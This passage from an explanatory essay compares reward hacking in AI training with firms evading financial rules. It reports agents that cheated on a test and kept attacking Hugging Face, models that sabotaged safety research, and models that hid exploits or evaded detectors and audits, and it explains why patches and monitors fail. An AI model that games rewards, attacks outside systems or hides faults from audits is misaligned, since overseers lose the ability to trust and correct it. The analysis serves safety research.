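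Agents might then appeal whenever a task is difficult. The proposal therefore requires an agent to state the probability, p, that its appeal will succeed. The agent receives a penalty of (p − o)², known as the Brier score, where o is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. The expected penalty is lowest when p equals the actual chance of success. If an appeal has a 30 percent chance of success and the agent states 0.3, its expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If it states 0.9, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9², or 0.57.

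But the score rewards only accurate predictions, so an agent could make a hopeless appeal, give it no chance of success and receive no penalty. Hopeless appeals would therefore need a separate penalty. An agent could also avoid penalties by never appealing. To prevent this, under the proposal, agents would sometimes have to estimate their chances at random moments, and some tasks would be ones the developer knew to be impossible. Agents might learn to recognise these planted tasks, so the random checks would have to continue.

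The proposal would also reward an agent for exploiting the judge's mistakes if it could predict them, because the penalty depends on the judge's ruling. Requiring evidence that is easy to check would reduce this risk but not remove it. The proposal is still speculative.

OpenAI's response to the incident includes a simpler version of the idea. The company is expanding its use of graders that assess both whether and how a model completed a task. These graders reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

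Rewarding reports of broken tasks could encourage a model to give up too early. Suppose a solution earns 1 and an accepted report earns 0.8, but the grader wrongly accepts 25 percent of reports about solvable tasks. A false report then earns 0.2 on average, which is more than an honest attempt earns when the model's chance of solving the task is below 20 percent. Giving up early may be acceptable if the alternative is a break-in, and a more accurate grader would reduce the incentive to do it.

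Grading the method can also give a model something new to game. In the July incident, most agents already had the right answer from cheating. Some had read that the test also checked whether an agent had found its answer in the intended way, and many continued attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the further attacks did not improve their scores.

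## Where firms and trained models are alike, and where they differ

The agents kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a check on their methods, and the brokerage firms cut staff to escape a rule on recording phone calls. Both the check and the rule changed behaviour without achieving their purpose. The table compares the main cases.

| Ban or fix | Did cheating still pay? | Closest substitute | Measured result | Strength of evidence |
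|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day reporting of option grants, 2002 | Yes, a low grant price was worth as much as before | Timing news around grants | Manipulated share of unscheduled grants fell from 23.0% to 10.0%; a dip around scheduled grants appeared in later data | Good for the fall, weak for the switch |
| Sarbanes-Oxley limits on accruals, 2002 | Yes, profit targets remained | Cutting research, overproducing | Accrual management fell for some years; studies disagree about the substitute | Conflicting |
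| FINRA's rules on high-risk brokers, from 2018 | Yes, commissions stayed the same | Selling annuities as insurance | More of the targeted brokers left FINRA, and some kept selling | Good for departures, weak for total harm |
| German dividend tax, 2007 | Yes, through foreign banks | The same trade with a foreign bank | Trades continued | Weak, with no before-and-after study |
| German dividend tax, 2012 | No, within Germany | Cum-cum, or trading in other countries | Excess share trading vanished; activity rose in three other countries | Strong in Germany, moderate abroad |
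| Credit card fee limits, 2010 | Much less | Higher interest rates | Fees fell with no clear rise elsewhere | Strong on fees, imprecise on substitutes |
| Debit card fee cap, 2011 | Not above the cap | Monthly account fees | Banks recovered an estimated 30–60% | Fairly strong |
| SocioHack's patches | Yes, the best-ranked plan still earned reward | Reworded versions of old exploits | Scores fell, but the search continued | Moderate, with no unpatched runs |
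| Blocking the leading exploit of an AI judge | Yes | Another exploit the model already used | Cheating began only 10 and 20 steps later | Clear, but only two runs |
| Evolving penalties in counselling | Less, once a penalty covered the habit | New verbal habits | Fewer than two listed habits per reply, against more than four | Moderate, with one run of each kind |

The table can't show how often bans fail, because researchers tend to study rules they suspect of failing. It also favours suppression in one respect, because evidence that a banned act declined is usually better than evidence that something else replaced it. Counting the banned act is easier than tracking everything that might replace it.

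### What makes displacement more likely

Suppose the authorities ban exploit A. An optimizer that relied on it will turn to exploit B, and not to honest work, if

v − s − pF > h

Here v is the reward from B, s is the cost of finding and learning it, p is the chance of being caught, F is the loss if caught, and h is the reward from honest work. If v is 8, s is 1, p is 10 percent and F is 10, B is worth 6, which beats honest work at 5. Raising p to 30 percent lowers B's worth to 4, and so does raising s to 3.

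A fixed target favours displacement because banning one exploit makes the alternatives more valuable. A company that can no longer use accruals still has a gap in its profits to fill. Cohen and colleagues found that companies switched to real earnings management, as this predicts, but *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* reports that real earnings management fell too, although companies still had targets. For many of them, reaching the target may no longer have been worth the cost. Conversely, after the debit card cap, banks raised other charges even though they had no set total to reach, probably because the need to cover an account's costs can work much like a target.

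When a substitute is already available, s is close to zero. After FINRA's proposals, departures rose among targeted brokers who held insurance licences but not among those without one. Credit card banks could have raised their opening interest rates but apparently did not, probably because customers compare those rates. What a substitute pays matters more than whether it is available. Payoffs had a similar influence on backdating itself, which Heron and Lie found was more common at companies with volatile share prices, where choosing a date in hindsight is worth more.

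When a patch covers only the wording of an exploit, the replacement (B) can be almost the same as the original (A). Liu and colleagues tested how well exploits survived when each new patch applied to all of them. Exploits that the model found in training took about as many separate patches to close as those found by recombining old plans, but the ones found in training lasted much longer over five rounds. Repeated narrow patches can still work, as the grader repairs and the counselling penalties did. A patch aimed at the mechanism can still displace an exploit to places the patch doesn't cover. Germany's 2012 reform, for example, removed the basis of cum-ex only in Germany.

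Weak detection of the next exploit keeps p low. *hacktrace* (2026) tested this by training a model on programming problems with the reward

R − λψ

where R is 1 if the code passes the visible tests and 0 if it fails, ψ is a detector's suspicion on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the detector gives a shortcut 0.6 and an honest failure 0. The shortcut earns 0.4 when λ is 1, so it still beats failing honestly. When λ is 2 it earns −0.2 and loses.

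With the penalty weight λ at 1 and longer training, the model cheated in 0.0 percent of cases under one detector and 50.9 percent under another, although the researchers had fitted both to the same labelled examples. With λ at 0.5, the first detector was no help. After 120 steps, the model cheated in 81 percent of cases under it and 53 percent under the second. At that weight, even a shortcut that the detector flags with certainty receives a reward of 0.5, so the model is still rewarded for cheating however good the detection is.

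Old exploits can also return in a new setting if the reward stays the same. Baldo and colleagues repeated their counselling experiment with conversations of up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model now had access to the earlier replies, so it might have scored repetition lower. When its score was the only reward, the benchmark score again rose and then fell. A run with penalties produced some of the same habits as before, including stacked questions and menus of options.

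### How training differs from regulation

People respond to rules before the rules take effect. Firms dismissed brokers before FINRA's restrictions began, and sales of expensive annuities fell once the government proposed a fiduciary duty. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model based on rewards it has already received, so a penalty doesn't directly discourage an exploit the model has never tried. A model can read a ban in its instructions, but the model in SocioHack kept searching for exploits after reading each patch. A fine makes a practice less profitable even if every bank pays it, but a penalty has no effect if every reply in a training group receives it.

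A ban usually leaves a firm's interest in profit intact, and the firm can lobby against the rule or challenge it in court, whereas training changes the model itself. In the puzzle experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, penalising one kind of cheating also reduced another, but a ban on one kind of trade would rarely make a bank more honest about its other business. Changing the model can also do harm. Models rewarded for cheating have gone on to sabotage safety research, and a penalty for admitting to an exploit can teach a model to hide it. Punishment can change people too, so the difference between them and models is one of degree.

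Developers have better tools than legislators for finding out what a ban did. They can repeat a training run from the same starting point with one exploit blocked, and they can change the reward without telling anyone. Legislators cannot rerun history and normally have to publish their plans, though they can sometimes run trials, as the SEC did with short selling. Liu and colleagues also suggest training a model against a draft rule before it takes effect and having legal experts check the loopholes it finds. The results might be poorer than on SocioHack's historical rules, because the model's training data would not include the loopholes of a law that nobody had yet used.

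Being able to inspect everything also doesn't mean that everything is inspected. In the counselling study, the model that wrote the penalties read only about one reply in 80, in batches of 32, and needed at least two examples of a fault in a batch. If a habit appears independently in 10 percent of replies, a batch has about an 84 percent chance of including enough examples. For a habit in 1 percent of replies, the chance is about 4 percent per batch, but about 80 percent that at least one of the 40 batches in a full run will include enough. This method suits habits that spread, but it would be a poor way to catch a rare and serious fault.

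The other major difference is that models improve from year to year. A bank today employs much the same kind of people as a bank in 2002, so a rule that has held for several years has passed a reasonable test. But if a patch holds for one model, that model's good behaviour is only weak evidence that the patch will hold for a successor that can find more options.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

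Economists and lawyers have long studied how a person can direct an agent with different interests. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this research to AI. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. People can rarely write one, and similar problems arise in designing rewards for AI.

| Why contracts have gaps | Why rewards have gaps |
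|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every situation | Designers overlook side effects |
| Drafting takes time and money | So does engineering |
| A court could not verify some actions | Nobody knows how to train a model on some goals |
| The parties expect to renegotiate | Developers expect to revise the reward |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them. Employers face a similar problem when they can measure only some parts of a job. Paying teachers for test scores, for example, draws effort away from creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may produce better teaching. In the same way, a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed if its designers can measure cooperation with other drivers only roughly. Unlike a patch, a weaker reward reduces the incentive to favor speed, though it also makes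 the car somewhat slower.

Another remedy in economics is to sell the business to the agent, who then bears the full results of each decision. The AI version would base part of a photo-tagging system's reward on the social network's size, its advertising revenue and any bad publicity. This remedy is limited in the financial cases because the banks behind the dividend trades already owned their profits, while the German treasury bore the loss. Ownership gives the agent the owner's incentives, which helps the public only if the owner also pays for harm to others.

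The paper's main point is that outside norms fill the gaps in a worker's contract but not in a robot's reward. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room and doesn't mention a vase in the way. The worker walks around it, because courts, custom and conscience add an unwritten term against breaking things. A robot rewarded only for boxes has no such term. Giving it a list of norms would not be enough, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, for example, the vase may not matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can consult a community's norms as people do.

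Language models have made part of this easier since 2018. They were trained on a lot of text about vases and can usually describe what a considerate worker would do. But a model's ability to describe a norm doesn't make its reward depend on that norm. SocioHack's model could recognise some of its own exploits, but its reward gave it no incentive to avoid them.

Human workers also arrive with interests of their own, whereas designers choose an AI system's goal, so in principle the system's goal matches theirs. The goals diverge once training begins with an imperfect reward. An employer who discovers a mistake in a contract may have to pay the worker to accept new terms, and the amount depends partly on the old contract. Developers can just edit the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the possibility that a much more capable system would withhold information to protect its original reward,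 in which case developers might have to offer it something too. They call this part of their analysis speculative.

### When a reward can never be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether an imperfect reward could be safe in principle. They compared a true reward, which captures what people want, with a proxy, the reward that training uses. A policy is a way of behaving, and J is the total reward it can expect. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

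J<sub>true</sub>(π) < J<sub>true</sub>(π′) and J<sub>proxy</sub>(π) > J<sub>proxy</sub>(π′)

In other words, some change raises the proxy and makes the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer those two. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, a choice of rooms that scores higher is never worse for the owner, so leaving the kitchen out of the proxy is harmless.

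This safety disappears once the robot can act partly at random. If it cleans only the attic, every day, its proxy score is 1 and the result is worth 1. If it cleans the attic on 90 percent of days and the kitchen every day, its proxy score is 0.9 but the result is worth 1.9, so the proxy now ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the problem is general. If a policy can vary the probabilities of its actions freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. This is because each reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If policies are points on a map, each reward has straight contour lines. When the two sets of lines run at even slightly different angles, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. This is true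 even among policies that score close to the maximum, because a small region of the map still has room for such a step.

The result is different for a finite list of policies, such as those that never act at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for such a list, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem, because the original version fails when all the policies lie on a single line of the map. With only two policies, for example, a proxy that prefers either one must agree with the true reward or reverse it. Even the corrected theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, and that proxy might be of little use for training.

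The theorem means that patching a reward with penalties replaces one imperfect reward with another. However many penalties are added, the reward stays hackable in this sense unless it ranks all behaviour as people would. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what the system can do or how hard it optimises, or using methods that do not maximise a reward.

The theorem does not mean that training will find an exploit, or that the exploit will do much damage. A robot that already cleans the kitchen can keep doing so without lowering its proxy reward, unless it is short of time. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments with deliberately faulty rewards, in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings. They also admit that their definition may be too strict. It counts a reward for washing dishes as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though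 no dishwashing robot is likely to find that policy.

The result is more hopeful under a looser definition, in which a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than a chosen reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a reward repaired by its method is not hackable in this sense. The guarantee still allows some cheating, as long as the policy earns at least as much true reward overall as the reference policy.

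### Can repeated correction keep up?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's article on Arbital treats patching as a losing strategy for systems that keep getting more capable. Chess programmers don't need a list of forbidden moves because they can define winning exactly, so a better search means better play. But if an early program kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some odd reason, banning that edge might only send the queen to the left edge. Outside games, people can seldom define success so exactly, and Yudkowsky doubts that any set of examples they label would cover all the ways a plan can go wrong. He recommends restricting an AI to approved kinds of strategy.

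More computing power could widen the gap. A model in training can make millions of attempts and receive a score for each, but people can judge relatively few of them. If patches depend on those judgements, extra computing power lets the model make more attempts without giving the people who write the patches more information.

The best reply is that models can do some of the patching. When researchers trained an auditor model against a hacker model and repeatedly repaired the graders, models searched on both sides, so extra computing power also helped the defence. Recognising an exploit is also often easier than inventing one. Even if patches must fail against unlimited search, they may work against the systems that developers actually build.

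Paul Christiano objected that sensible developers would not build a maximiser with a list of exceptions. Yudkowsky answered that systems designed to seek human approval would probably end up maximising too. Tests of MONA partly support both views, since rewarding approval stopped multi-step schemes but not single steps that only looked good.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay by the researcher Samuel Bowman, argues for repeated correction of AI systems about as capable as human experts. Developers would train a model and audit it in many ways, such as examining its internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training, change the method and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release. In a modest early example from the essay, partly trained versions of Claude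 3.7 showed signs of reward hacking, and changes to the training partly reduced them.

Unlike adding a penalty to the finished model, going back can remove whatever else the model learned from the exploit. But after enough attempts, a bad model may pass by luck. Suppose each audit misses a bad model 30 percent of the time, the audits fail independently, and a good model always passes. The table shows the chance that the first model to pass is bad.

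| Share of training attempts that produce a good model | Two audits | Six audits |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 8% | 0.07% |
| One in 100 | 90% | 7% |

Extra audits make a passing result much more trustworthy, and so does a training method that usually works. A long run of failed attempts suggests that the method usually doesn't work, which is a reason to distrust the model that finally passes. Anthropic's essay acknowledges this problem and estimates that developers with a full set of excellent audits might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but that with only two or three audits, a handful of repetitions could be too many. It also predicts that the approach will become less effective once AI systems are much better than people at reasoning about safety.

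The calculation depends on the audits failing independently, and a model that had learned to hide its faults could pass several at once. John Wentworth makes this objection in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. In one of his examples, a software executive pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard, and they make the program fail silently instead of fixing the errors. Wentworth argues that training on human ratings has the same effect, because it favours mistakes that people overlook. Part of the measured fall in accrual management after Sarbanes-Oxley may likewise have been better concealment.

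Wentworth adds that trial and error cannot fix a problem that nobody thinks to look for, or one that appears too late. Engineers could find in a laboratory that leaded petrol made engines run smoothly, but its damage to people's health became clear only after decades of wide use.

Anthropic's essay addresses the worry about concealment by relying on methods that examine different things, so a model that evades one may still be caught by another. It also proposes a test in which researchers who know all the audits deliberately build a model with a serious fault and try to get it past them. If they succeeded, the audits would need improvement. If they failed, the result would be only indirect evidence of safety, because there are many other ways to build a bad model. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would at least show whether detection was falling behind.
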